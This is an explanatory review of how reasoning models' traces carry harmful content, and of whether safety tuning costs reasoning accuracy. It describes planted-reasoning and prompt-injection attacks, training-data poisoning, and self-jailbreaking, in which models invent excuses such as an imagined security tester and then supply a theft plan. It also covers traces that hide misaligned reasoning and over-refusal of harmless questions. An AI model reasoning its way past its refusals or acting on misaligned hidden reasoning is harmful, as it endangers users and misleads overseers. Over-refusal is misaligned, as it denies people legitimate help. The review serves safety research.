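# Keeping harmful content out of AI reasoning traces: defences and their cost in reasoning performance

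## Reasoning traces, harmful content and how the trade-off is measured

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate reasoning before its final answer. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek followed in January 2025 with R1, whose weights anyone can download. The intermediate reasoning is called a trace, a chain of thought, thinking or reasoning tokens. Writing a trace helps a model with mathematics, programming and other work that takes many steps, but harmful material can appear in the trace as well as in the answer. Developers have responded by cleaning training data, by training models further to refuse harmful requests or handle them safely (safety tuning), and by running software that monitors or steers the trace as the model writes it. A common claim is that each of these protections reduces reasoning ability.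 How well that claim holds up depends a good deal on what one counts as harm and as a loss of reasoning ability.

Anthropic's *Thinking*, a documentation page for developers using its Claude models, has a harmless example of a trace. The task is to find the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The trace uses Euclid's method of repeated division: 1071 is 2 × 462 with 147 left over, 462 is 3 × 147 with 21 left over, and 147 is exactly 7 × 21. The final answer is 21. The trace shows the method and every intermediate result, which the answer leaves out. If the request had been dangerous, those intermediate results might well have been the part worth withholding.

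Real traces are usually much longer. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for developers, gives a range from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens (word fragments) per response. In the notation of Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, a model M takes a prompt x and a context C and produces two things, a trace T and an answer A:

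$$T, A = M(x, C)$$

Wang and colleagues add that reasoning models hardly differ in structure from their underlying chat models. The difference comes from training, so later training can weaken it.

A trace is text the model produces, not necessarily an accurate record of how it reached its answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) identifies the accuracy of traces as the crucial assumption behind any attempt to catch bad behaviour by reading them. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) found that models can act on misaligned reasoning while giving explanations that look fine. A trace free of harmful content is therefore weaker evidence that a model is safe than one might hope.

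### Three routes into the trace

The literature often runs together three problems that differ in who wrote the harmful text and when.

In the simplest case, the model writes the harmful content itself. A user asks a harmful question, and the model works through the substance of it in the trace before declining in the final answer. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes this case, and *TRACE* (2026) points out that existing benchmarks overlook it because they judge only prompts and final answers. According to Sun and colleagues, a safe reply to a harmful prompt should recognise the harmful intent in the trace, contain no harmful content in either the trace or the answer, and keep the two consistent. The consistency condition rules out replies in which the trace concludes that the model should refuse but the answer complies.

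An attacker can also introduce harmful steps through the prompt. Xue, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Purity*, study attacks in which worked examples in the system prompt (the standing instructions placed before the user's text) teach the model to insert a bogus step whenever a certain trigger appears. The questions are harmless, some of them school mathematics, but the model gives a wrong answer with a plausible derivation. *I Think, Therefore I Attack* (2026) looks at agents, which are models that use tools and act on outside material. In these attacks, the planted text imitates the style of the model's own trace, and the possible damage includes leaked data. The paper recommends that defenders detect reasoning-style text in the input and treat it as hostile.

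An attacker can intervene even earlier, by planting reasoning in the training data. The attack in *Thought-Transfer* (2026) alters reasoning examples for one set of tasks to change the model's responses on other tasks that the examples never mention. The poisoned models also scored better on standard benchmarks, so a developer who checked only for lost accuracy would have missed the attack. A filter that looked for statistically unusual text failed to identify the poisoned examples, and language models acting as judges raised many false alarms against one variant of the attack.

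Wang and colleagues distinguish planted prompts from planted training data in their survey. The confusion comes mostly from vocabulary. In a paper about planted reasoning, Xue and colleagues use "alignment tax" for the performance lost on ordinary tasks when safety filtering is aggressive. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses its title phrase for the accuracy that models lose when they learn to refuse harmful questions. Going by the terms alone, a reader could think the two papers test the same thing.

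Harmful content that a model writes itself and false reasoning planted in its prompt are different problems, as the effect of a refusal shows most clearly. Refusing a harmful question is the right outcome, but refusing a school mathematics problem because the prompt contains a bogus step leaves the user without an answer and lets the attacker disrupt the service. Xue and colleagues therefore rank a successful attack as the worst outcome, a refusal as better, and spotting the bogus step and still reaching the correct answer as the best. Guard models, which are separate classifiers that label text as safe or unsafe, have a similar limitation, since one trained to recognise dangerous topics would probably not flag a false line of arithmetic. Good results against self-written harmful content are thus very little evidence that a defence works against planted reasoning, and vice versa.

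### Who can read the trace

Anyone who runs an open-weight model, one whose trained weights are public, can read everything it writes. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, which covers the company's own open-weight models, offers developers the raw trace for analysis and safety research. It warns that the trace may contain harmful content or reveal a developer's private instructions, and advises developers to show end users a summary rather than the trace itself. OpenAI does this in its own products, where a second model reviews the trace and blocks harmful content. Nothing in a downloaded model forces developers to follow this advice.

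OpenAI and Anthropic do not give developers the raw reasoning traces of their hosted models, so in ordinary use nobody outside the companies reads them. OpenAI's API offers an optional summary instead, and OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* gives safety as the reason. Anthropic returns either a summary written by a different model or an empty field, which is the default on many recent Claude models. *Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret* (2026), which worked with open-weight models, cautions that hiding the trace at the interface may not be enough by itself.

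*Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) studied leaks of personal records in four model families with a thinking mode. In 3 to 49 percent of complete replies, the protected information appeared in the trace but not in the answer. The open-weight model Qwen3 8B leaked records in 55 percent of its final answers with thinking off and 42 percent with thinking on. Counting the trace as well raised exposure with thinking on to 65 percent. Thinking therefore made this model safer for users who see only its answers, but less safe for users who also see the trace. An instruction to keep personal data out of the reasoning did not significantly reduce the leaks that appeared only in the trace in any model.

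Hiding a trace addresses disclosure but not influence, because the hidden text still affects the answer, or the next action if the model is an agent. Planted reasoning works mainly through influence, so an attacker may not care whether anyone reads the trace.

Outsiders can grade raw traces only where developers release them, so most of the evidence on trace safety comes from open-weight models. Sun and colleagues list trace-safety scores for Claude 4 Sonnet beside those of open models, but Anthropic's settings return a summary at most, so the Claude scores were probably not based on raw traces.

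### How developers retrain a model

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights to make example traces and answers more probable. In safety tuning, a typical example pairs a harmful request with a trace that assesses the request and an answer that declines it. Another model often writes the examples, and they may not resemble what the model being trained would have written. This mismatch, called distribution shift, affects how much of its reasoning performance the model keeps.

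In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a scorer rates them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The scorer can be a simple check, such as whether the number is right or the program runs, or another language model with a list of criteria. It can score only the final answer or also the steps in the trace. Xue and colleagues use one reward for a correct answer and another for marking off malicious steps.

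Much of the recent work uses a version called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which scores several answers to one prompt against each other. If response *i* receives the reward R<sub>i</sub>, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

where the mean and the standard deviation run over the group. Suppose a model writes four responses to a prompt and two earn a reward of 1 and two a reward of 0. The mean is 0.5 and so is the standard deviation, so the good responses get an advantage of +1 and the bad ones −1. If all four had earned the same reward there would be no difference to learn from. Sun and colleagues discard prompts that their model already handles reliably for this reason. GRPO usually includes a penalty as well, which keeps the model from drifting too far from a reference version of itself.

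Developers can combine either kind of training with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small added set. A square weight matrix with 4,096 rows has about 16.8 million entries, while a rank-8 LoRA addition to it has 65,536, or 0.4 percent as many. LoRA is attractive for safety tuning because such a small change might preserve more of the model's reasoning ability, although training few weights can still change behaviour a lot.

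### Measuring safety

The harmful score is the percentage of harmful test questions that receive a harmful answer. Huang and colleagues asked each model 1,000 questions from a public collection called BeaverTails and used a moderation model to judge the answers. It judged only the answers, so a model can get a low score even if its reasoning traces are full of harmful material that its answers leave out.

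The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack produces the intended result. For a jailbreak (a prompt worded to get around a model's safety training), that result is a harmful answer. For the planted reasoning that Xue and colleagues study, it is a wrong answer to an innocent question. An attack success rate of 20 percent therefore means something different in the two settings, and neither figure is comparable with a harmful score of 20 percent on undisguised questions. Some papers also report the complement, the share of attacks that a model withstands, for which higher is better.

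These measures depend on the quality of the judge and the questions. Sun and colleagues checked their judge, a guard model called Llama Guard, against human labels. It agreed with people on 99 percent of the outputs of their safety-tuned model but on only 89 percent of those of the untuned baseline. Wang and colleagues found that model rankings flip between datasets. DeepSeek-R1 was safer than DeepSeek-V3, the chat model behind it, on one benchmark, but V3 was safer on another, by an average of 21.7 points in attack success rate.

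### Measuring the cost

A safety measure can make a model less useful in three ways, and studies often report only one of them.

Most of the argument is about lost accuracy, meaning that the model solves fewer mathematics, science or programming problems than it did before. Over-refusal means declining a harmless request, usually because it resembles a harmful one, as when somebody asks how to kill a frozen computer program. Researchers measure it as the share of harmless test prompts that a model refuses. Defences can also cause delays or interruptions. A monitor takes time to read the trace, and one that halts generation can stop a legitimate task halfway. Safety tuning can also slow a model down if it teaches the model to write more. Sun and colleagues saw average response length rise gradually during training and took it as a sign of more elaborate safety reasoning. They may be right,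 but longer responses also take more time and money to generate.

Only lost accuracy enters the usual definition of the safety tax. Sun and colleagues write it as a formula. Let J be a model's average performance on harmless reasoning tasks. Then

$$\text{safety tax} = \max(0,\; J_{\text{before}} - J_{\text{after}})$$

where "before" and "after" refer to the same model on either side of safety tuning. Take a made-up model that scores 80, 60 and 40 percent on three benchmarks, an average of 60. After safety tuning it scores 78, 57 and 36, an average of 57, and the safety tax is 3 points. If it had scored 82, 61 and 40 instead, the average would have risen to 61 and the tax would be 0, since the formula does not go negative.

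The formula can mislead in three ways. First, an average can stay the same when one score falls. With scores of 90, 60 and 33, the made-up model again averages 61 and its tax is 0, although it has lost 7 points on the hardest benchmark. Second, the formula doesn't count refusals of harmless requests, so a model could keep all its accuracy, start refusing a third of those requests and still have a tax of 0. Third, some developers mix mathematics and programming problems into safety tuning. The comparison then measures the net effect of the safety tuning and the added problems, so a model can score slightly higher than it did before but well below what it would have reached with the mathematics alone.

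Setting negative values to zero also biases the measurement, because chance alone then produces an apparent tax. AIME24, one of the most popular tests, has only 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 points. Suppose a model has an even chance on each question both before and after safety tuning, so that the true tax is zero. One run of the test will typically miss the true score by about 9 points, and the difference between two runs will vary by about 13. Setting every apparent gain to zero and averaging over many repetitions gives a false tax of roughly 5 points. The actual noise is smaller, because a model gets some questions right nearly every time, but the bias runs in the same direction. It is safer to look at the signed difference over several benchmarks and several runs.

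*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces the term "safety tax" to "alignment tax", which Askell and colleagues discussed in 2021 as the possibility that safety-trained models are weaker than those without safety training. Huang and colleagues applied the idea to reasoning models after an experiment in which safety tuning lowered accuracy. They wrote that the trade-off seems unavoidable under the procedure they tested, in which safety tuning follows reasoning training as a separate stage.

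Wang and colleagues go further and define the safety tax as the phenomenon that safety tuning "will inevitably sacrifice model general performance". This seems to me untestable, because the definition already assumes a loss, so an experiment that found none would fall outside the definition rather than count against it.

Sun and colleagues claim to have eliminated the tax. Anyone can check this under their formula by measuring J twice, but the claim would be self-contradictory under the survey's definition.

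## Benchmark measurements of unsafe traces behind safe answers

Most safety tests grade only the final answer, but several groups have also graded traces, mostly in models as their developers released them. Their results differ widely, in large part because they count different things. Some count traces that contain harmful text, while others count traces that misjudge the risk in a request, even if those traces contain no harmful text.

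### What the Beyond Safe Answers benchmark counts

Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Safe Answers*, suspected that models often refuse a request because it resembles their training examples, without working out what is dangerous about it. To test this, they built BSA, a benchmark of 2,000 questions, each annotated with its risks. 1,200 questions contain several risks, and a model may stop at the most obvious one. Another 600 contain a subtle risk that a model may overlook. The last 200 combine a dangerous request with a harmless one that looks dangerous.

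The model answers each question five times. Let s<sub>i</sub> be 1 if answer *i* is safe and t<sub>i</sub> be 1 if trace *i* assesses the risks correctly, and 0 otherwise. With k = 5,

$$\text{Safe@1} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i, \qquad \text{Think@1} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} t_i$$

and the benchmark score is the average over all questions. A stricter version, Think@k, gives credit only if all five traces are correct.

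Sun and colleagues report these scores for the model they trained and for several undefended models. DeepSeek-R1 has a Safe@1 of 94.63 percent and a Think@1 of 37.98 percent. Claude 4 Sonnet has 98.98 and 48.89 percent. Subtracting Think@1 from Safe@1 shows that at least 56 percent of R1's responses, and at least 50 percent of Claude's, combined a safe answer with a trace that got the risks wrong.

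Think@1 doesn't measure whether a trace contains dangerous text, so these results don't show that half of the safe answers have such text behind them. The grading instructions that Zheng and colleagues gave their judge include a question about talking one's way out of a traffic stop while carrying LSD to sell. The sample trace contains an objection to deceiving the police and a decision to refuse, but no mention of the drug dealing. It fails, although nothing in it would help a criminal. In another sample, the user asks what one can buy on black markets and also how to shop online normally. The trace identifies the risk in the first question but fails too, because it treats the ordinary shopping question as equally suspect. Conversely, a trace could identify every risk, go on to work through the dangerous details and still pass, because the judge is instructed to check only how well the trace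 assesses the risks.

R1's score also depends on the mix of questions. Its traces were correct on 67 percent of the questions with a subtle risk and 53 percent of those with a harmless part, but on only 21 percent of those with several risks, which make up three fifths of the benchmark. If the three types had equal weight, R1 would score 47 percent instead of 38. Arguably, a model also need not identify a second risk once it has found one sufficient reason to refuse.

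Zheng and colleagues also chose the questions for difficulty. They tested them on five models, including R1, and kept only the questions on which at least three models showed the fault. Low scores are therefore partly a product of the selection, and Think@1 is a poor guide to how often a model misjudges risks in ordinary use. It is better suited to comparing models, although the selection puts the five models used for filtering at a disadvantage. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was not one of the five, has the highest Think@1 score, 54.57 percent, on the leaderboard that Zheng and colleagues published later. None of the leaderboard's 23 models dates from 2026.

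Comparisons between papers are riskier still, because scores can differ by 16 points even for the same model. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model that DeepSeek trained on R1's output, has a Think@1 of 8.72 percent in the original paper and 24.62 percent in the one by Sun and colleagues, both before any safety tuning. Random sampling is unlikely to explain the gap, since another model, Qwen3-32B, stayed between 31.9 and 34.0 percent when Zheng and colleagues ran it under nine sampling settings.

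### Harmful text in the trace

In *Chain of Risk*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested 15 reasoning models for harmful text in both their traces and their answers. Each model received about 41,000 prompts from public collections of harmful requests and jailbreaks. Two language models then graded the trace and the answer separately on 20 principles, such as physical harm and privacy, from 1 (no concern) to 5 (severe violation). A response counts as a "leak" if the trace scores 4 or more on at least one principle and the answer scores below 4 on all of them. For example, when asked how to poison food, GLM-Z1-9B considered the dose, how to mask the taste and how to avoid detection in its trace, then refused in its answer and suggested a crisis line. Some responses instead have a harmless-looking trace followed by an unsafe answer, which Li and colleagues call an "escape".

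Traces scored worse than answers on average in all 15 models, including two from 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.5. The gaps were small. Gemini's was the largest at 0.028 points, and Kimi's was 0.018. Each is an average over 20 principles and thousands of prompts, many of which caused no problems. A trace with one violation graded 5, followed by an answer with no violations, has a gap of 0.2. Gemini's average could mean that about 14 percent of its responses had that gap and the rest had none, but tiny differences on nearly every prompt would produce the same average, so it can't be converted into a leak rate. Severe failures of all kinds were concentrated in a few small models, especially DeepMath-Zero-7B and two models distilled from R1.

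The graders probably saw only summaries of the traces from the two Claude models in the study. If those summaries left out harmful details, the figures would make the models look safer than they are.

In *TRACE*, 46 percent of the 5,000 traces and 45 percent of the answers were unsafe. However, 57 percent of the prompts were themselves unsafe, and two of the four models that wrote the traces had been modified to remove their refusals. *TRACE* included these models to get a variety of behaviour. The 46 percent therefore describes the make-up of a test set, not the rate at which reasoning models produce harmful traces.

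All of these tests rely heavily on harmful requests, so they may miss part of the problem. *More Sail than Ballast*, a poster at the machine learning conference ICML 2026, reports that models can also reveal dangerous knowledge when a question is sensitive but innocent. When asked to explain the chemical background of the weapon lewisite, models analysed its synthesis in the trace without recognising the risk. Refusing such a question would be wrong, so a benchmark that rewards refusals would not detect the fault.

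Every rate in this literature also depends on an automated judge. Zheng and colleagues compared three such judges with the majority verdict of five human experts on 2,000 responses. GPT-4o agreed with the experts 93.7 percent of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 82.8 percent, so the choice of judge could move a score by several points. The baseline for agreement is high. The published error rates imply that the experts passed only about 31 percent of the responses, so a judge that failed every response would have agreed with them about 69 percent of the time.

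Li and colleagues had people check 80 samples, and the two model judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, agreed with the people at least as well as the people agreed with each other. But both judges were also among the 15 models under test. Long traces are also harder to grade. *Beyond Safe Answers* (2026), a later paper on safety tuning that shares the benchmark's title, warns that a single score for a whole trace can miss a short unsafe passage. Most of the guard models tested in *TRACE* did worst on traces.

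### Self-jailbreaking

A faulty trace matters partly because it can affect the answer. In an early assessment of R1, *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) observed that the model's thinking usually determines whether the final answer is safe. Across models, *SafeRBench* (2025) found a correlation of about −0.95 between how well models recognise harmful intent in the trace and how risky their answers are. Zheng and colleagues likewise found that models with a higher Think@1 tend to have a higher Safe@1. One might therefore expect a model that recognises a harmful request to refuse it.

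*Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2026) shows that models given reasoning training on harmless material, such as mathematics or code, often reason their way into answering harmful questions. The questions were plainly harmful, with no trick in the wording. One asked for a plan to steal customers' credit card details from a shop. The model's trace identifies this as a serious crime but then raises the possibility that the user is a security professional testing defences, which the request never mentioned, and the answer supplies a plan. Other traces conclude that the question must be hypothetical or meant for a story. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking because the model supplies the excuses that an attacker would otherwise have to write.

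The test used the 313 harmful prompts of the StrongREJECT benchmark and nine reasoning models with between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters. Before reasoning training, fewer than 5 percent of the prompts got a harmful answer. Afterwards, between 60 and 95 percent did, depending on the model. Self-jailbreaking appeared in 20 to 60 percent of these failures, so a large share had some other cause. GPT-5 detected the self-jailbreaking, with 93.9 percent precision and 93.0 percent recall on 250 hand-labelled traces.

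The exact rates probably depend on two design choices. Yong and Bach set a low threshold for a harmful answer, 2 on a scale from 1 to 5, and fixed the thinking at 500 tokens, far less than many models normally use. Neither choice seems likely to explain a jump from under 5 percent to over 60 percent.

The models could still recognise harmful requests. In more than 85 percent of the self-jailbreaking cases, the trace correctly described the request as harmful or illegal. When Yong and Bach had three models classify the prompts, the models labelled 95 to 99 percent of them unsafe. The models also had not copied the excuses from their training data. One of them, s1.1, learned to reason from only 1,000 examples, and a search of those examples found none of the typical phrases, such as "maybe the user".

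The excuses also seem to make the model more likely to comply. Yong and Bach identified two patterns in the internal activity of s1.1-7B, one that tracks its readiness to comply and one that tracks the perceived harmfulness of a request. They measured both before and after a self-jailbreaking sentence, then returned to the same point in the trace and had the model rewrite the sentence until it no longer contained an excuse. Over 102 cases, the original sentences raised the compliance measure by 3.1 on average and lowered perceived harmfulness by 2.9. The rewritten ones changed them by −0.2 and 0.1. Since the preceding text was identical, the sentence itself must have caused the difference. Artificially raising perceived harmfulness after an excuse brought back many of the refusals.

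As a remedy, Yong and Bach added safety examples to the original reasoning data and retrained the model from its starting point. Fifty examples were enough for the new model to refuse more than 95 percent of harmful requests in the safety tests, with no loss on MATH-500 (competition mathematics) or GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science).

This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to make models safe with little loss of reasoning performance, but the main experiment covers one 7-billion-parameter model and two accuracy tests. It also included safety examples in the reasoning training from the start, whereas Huang and colleagues found a loss when safety tuning was a separate, later stage, so the two results don't contradict each other. The remedy also improved the answers much more than the traces. About 37 percent of the new model's safe responses still had self-jailbreaking in the trace, even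 though the model didn't act on it, so the remedy is at best a partial solution for developers who show traces to users.

### What reasoning training does to safety

A broader audit, *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, June 2026), also found that reasoning training can undo earlier safety work. It compared reasoning models with the instruction-tuned chat models they were built from, and covered three training methods: supervised fine-tuning on traces, reinforcement learning, and distillation from a stronger reasoning model. The tests dealt with safety, toxic language, stereotyping, moral judgement, privacy and questions about unfamiliar events. The audit graded only final answers, so it did not directly measure harmful content in the traces.

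In its headline comparison, accuracy rose from 49.8 to 70.8 percent on MATH-500 and from 6.7 to 20.0 percent on AIME 2024, while the safety score fell from 80 to 20 percent. The safety figure comes from distilled models, the stereotyping figure from models trained with reinforcement learning, and the other four from supervised fine-tuning. Because it combines results from different models, the chart is too bleak as a profile of a typical reasoning model.

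After supervised fine-tuning, average toxicity rose from 17.7 to 41.9 percent under neutral instructions, and it was almost as high when the instructions explicitly prohibited toxic language. Reinforcement learning raised toxicity less, to 31.4 percent, but made stereotyping worse than either of the other methods did. When the prompt contained examples of refusing to disclose personal data, the fine-tuned models leaked it in 83 percent of cases, compared with 22 percent for the chat models. When the examples encouraged disclosure, the fine-tuned models leaked data less often than the chat models, in 88 percent of cases compared with 97 percent.

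Some of the apparent decline is over-refusal. After supervised fine-tuning, accuracy on short moral questions dropped from 59.1 to 25.7 percent, but the share of these harmless questions that the models refused rose from 0.5 to 82.7 percent. Refusals can't count as correct answers, so the drop is weak evidence about the models' moral judgement. The results suggest that reasoning training can make a model refuse too much in one area and too little in another.

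The audit measures how adding reasoning affects safety, which is the reverse of the safety tax. Even if reasoning training badly weakens refusals, repairing them could reduce reasoning performance a great deal or not at all. The BSA scores leave the same question open. Zheng and colleagues use the term "Safety Alignment Tax" for the excessive caution toward harmless requests that they found after fine-tuning six Qwen3 models on safety examples. In the largest model, the share of correct traces on questions with a harmless part fell from 57.0 to 49.8 percent, while overall Think@1 rose from 34.0 to 36.5. Neither score measures whether the model got worse at mathematics.

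## Fine-tuning experiments that found a loss of reasoning accuracy

The idea that safety tuning makes reasoning models worse at mathematics and science comes largely from one experiment, which Huang and colleagues published in March 2025. In the worst case, a model solved 92 percent of a set of competition problems before safety tuning and 49 percent afterward.

### The Safety Tax experiment

Huang and colleagues tested a two-stage procedure in which safety tuning follows reasoning training. They downloaded models that had already been trained to reason, mainly s1.1-32B, a larger version of the model that Yong and Bach studied. They then used supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 harmful questions with safe responses, updating all the weights over five epochs (passes through the data). The learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, was 5 × 10⁻⁵. The fine-tuning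 took 10 to 15 minutes on eight graphics processors.

The study compared two datasets. In DirectRefusal, which was built for the study, every trace is the same sentence, "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. The second dataset consisted of 1,000 examples from SafeChain, an existing dataset with long traces that discuss the particular request. In one example, a user asks for classified details of FBI investigations, and the trace considers the user's possible motives, the law and the potential damage before deciding to refuse.

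The results for s1.1-32B, in percent, were:

| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average accuracy | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 16.70 |
| s1.1-32B before safety tuning | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.40 |
| After DirectRefusal | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.80 |
| After SafeChain | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.80 |

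Fine-tuning on DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers but lowered average accuracy by 31 points. This was more than the 23 points that reasoning training had added, and the tuned model did worse than the original chat model on all three tests. Fine-tuning on SafeChain lowered average accuracy by 7 points and cut the harmful score roughly in half.

Some of the "harmful" answers may be mild. One example from Huang and colleagues is a request for the Spanish equivalent of the f word. The untuned model finds it after a long search through its vocabulary. After fine-tuning on SafeChain, the model concludes that no such word exists but lists several other Spanish swear words, and this answer is still labelled "hate speech" and "offensive language". Huang and colleagues suggest that the model missed the word because its reasoning had deteriorated, which is possible, but one example is weak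 evidence.

They also tuned two other 32-billion-parameter models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (DeepSeek-32B) and LIMO-32B, and tested their accuracy on GPQA only. DirectRefusal lowered both models' accuracy by about 15 points and reduced their harmful scores to 6.3 percent for DeepSeek-32B and 1.2 percent for LIMO-32B. SafeChain lowered DeepSeek-32B's accuracy by about one point, from 55.56 to 54.55, and its harmful score from 50.7 to 42.1. LIMO-32B's accuracy fell by eight points with SafeChain, from 49.49 to 41.41, while its harmful score rose from 29.5 to 30.5.

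The LIMO result doesn't fit the metaphor of a tax very well, because the model lost reasoning accuracy without becoming safer. In the other five combinations of model and dataset, larger safety gains roughly went with larger losses of accuracy. But that could happen even if neither caused the other, since training that moves the weights further tends to change all of a model's behaviour more.

### SafeChain's original result

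Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeChain*, had reported a month earlier that safety tuning with their dataset preserved reasoning. They built the dataset because existing safety datasets contained no long traces. They took 50,000 requests from a public collection called WildJailbreak. Half were harmful and half harmless, and within each half, equal numbers were plainly worded and written to look like a jailbreak. A 70-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output wrote five responses to each request. Jiang and colleagues kept a request only if Llama Guard judged all five responses safe, then picked one of the five at random. This left 40,000 examples, 55 percent of them with harmless requests.

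They fine-tuned two smaller models of the same origin, R1-7B and R1-8B. For comparison, they also tuned both models on WJ-40K, a dataset that pairs the same 40,000 requests with responses by GPT-3.5, an older chat model that doesn't write long traces. In the table below, the last two rows give the percentage of safe responses on two sets of harmful prompts, and the other rows give percentage accuracy.

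| Test | R1-7B | + SafeChain | + WJ-40K | R1-8B | + SafeChain | + WJ-40K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 81.0 | 79.5 | 75.7 | 74.1 | 74.1 | 69.7 |
| MATH-500 | 83.4 | 83.6 | 79.4 | 86.6 | 83.2 | 70.0 |
| AIME24 | 40.0 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 16.7 | 43.3 | 16.7 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 39.0 | 63.4 | 62.2 | 45.1 | 54.9 | 51.2 |
| MBPP (programming) | 38.9 | 49.7 | 48.9 | 28.3 | 29.9 | 28.6 |
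| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 39.3 | 39.6 | 14.5 | 40.4 | 40.5 | 17.4 |
| StrongREJECT, safe | 36.4 | 53.4 | 95.2 | 46.6 | 62.3 | 98.1 |
| WildJailbreak, safe | 49.6 | 61.2 | 96.8 | 48.8 | 62.8 | 97.2 |

With SafeChain, average accuracy over the six reasoning tests rose by 4.6 points for R1-7B and 5.8 for R1-8B. 

Probably little of this improvement comes from better reasoning. R1-7B's HumanEval score rose from 39 to 62 percent even after tuning on WJ-40K, which has no long traces, while its LiveCodeBench score collapsed. HumanEval consists of short functions and LiveCodeBench of harder contest problems, yet the untuned model scored 39 percent on both. Its HumanEval score was probably too low for some incidental reason, such as badly formatted or repetitive output, which almost any tuning on tidy answers would fix. Jiang and colleagues' published code confirms that they used a repetition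 penalty on the programming tests, which discourages a model from reusing words even though programs have to reuse variable names. Apart from the erratic AIME24 scores, the remaining results support the claim that reasoning was preserved, but not that it improved.

With WJ-40K, R1-7B's average over the six tests fell by only 1.3 points, although it lost 25 points on LiveCodeBench.

WJ-40K and SafeChain contain the same requests, so the lower LiveCodeBench scores must come from the responses in WJ-40K. Training on WJ-40K also made the models much safer. SafeChain may have preserved reasoning because its traces resembled the models' own, or because it changed the models less.

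### Why the two studies disagree

Huang and colleagues' SafeChain result conflicts less with the original one than they suggest by presenting it as a contradiction. The two studies share only AIME24 and MATH-500. On MATH-500, R1-8B lost 3.4 points in the original study, close to the 4.2 that s1.1-32B lost in the later one.

The two studies also used different training data. Huang and colleagues took their 1,000 examples only from SafeChain's plainly worded harmful requests, so their models were trained only on refusals. In the original study, more than half of the examples showed a model reasoning about a harmless request, which may have helped preserve ordinary reasoning ability. This seems to be the most important difference, but the two studies differed in too many other ways to confirm it.

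The training settings are harder to interpret because Jiang and colleagues used a lower learning rate than Huang and colleagues but did far more training. Their learning rate was 1 × 10⁻⁵, a fifth of that in the later study. They trained for two epochs instead of five, but on 40,000 examples, so their models processed 80,000 examples in total, compared with 5,000 for Huang and colleagues.

Huang and colleagues suggest another explanation, that safety data reduces reasoning accuracy less when it resembles what the model would have written anyway. DeepSeek-32B, which lost only one point after training on SafeChain, had learned from R1's output, as had the model that wrote SafeChain's responses. R1-7B and R1-8B also learned from R1's output. The pattern fits this explanation, but SafeChain also did little to make DeepSeek-32B safer.

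### How much could be chance

A test score is an estimate from a limited number of questions. If a model answers a proportion p₁ of n questions correctly before tuning and p₂ afterwards, the standard error of the difference is approximately

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

As a rule of thumb, a difference of less than two standard errors could easily be chance. On AIME24's 30 problems, the fall from 40 to 30 percent after SafeChain is a fall from 12 correct answers to 9. The standard error is √(0.24/30 + 0.21/30) ≈ 0.122, or 12.2 points, which is more than the fall itself. Applying the formula to all three of s1.1-32B's tests gives:

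| Test | Questions | Correct before | Correct after SafeChain | Loss in points | Standard error | Loss ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 30 | 12 | 9 | 10.0 | 12.2 | 0.8 |
| GPQA | 198 | 116 | 102 | 7.1 | 5.0 | 1.4 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 458 | 437 | 4.2 | 1.9 | 2.2 |

The smallest loss has the best evidence. The average of the three scores fell by 7.1 points, with a standard error of about 4.5. Most of that noise comes from AIME24, which has the same weight in the average as the other tests. Counting every question equally gives a clearer result. The model got 586 of 728 questions right before fine-tuning on SafeChain and 548 afterwards, a loss of 38 with a standard error of about 14. SafeChain therefore probably reduced this model's accuracy, but the size of the loss is quite uncertain.

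This calculation treats the two scores as independent. Both models answered the same questions, so a question-by-question comparison would probably have a smaller error. But the formula doesn't account for differences between training runs, and Huang and colleagues report neither repeated runs nor error bars. Such omissions are common in the field. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 benchmark articles, only 16 percent of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

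The evidence that SafeChain reduced accuracy is weaker for the other two models. DeepSeek-32B dropped by one point, which is two questions out of 198, and LIMO-32B dropped by eight points, which is 16 questions, or 1.6 standard errors. Both results are compatible with either a moderate loss or no loss.

The drops in accuracy with DirectRefusal are too large to be due to chance. On MATH-500, s1.1-32B went from 458 correct answers to 244, a drop of about 17 standard errors. On GPQA, it went from 116 to 70, a drop of nearly five standard errors.

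### What else could lower the scores

A model whose test scores show a large and reliable drop may still be able to reason but have stopped doing so. DirectRefusal trains a model on a thousand examples, in five passes, to write one sentence of reasoning before answering. If the habit spread to mathematics problems, accuracy would fall because the model no longer worked through them.

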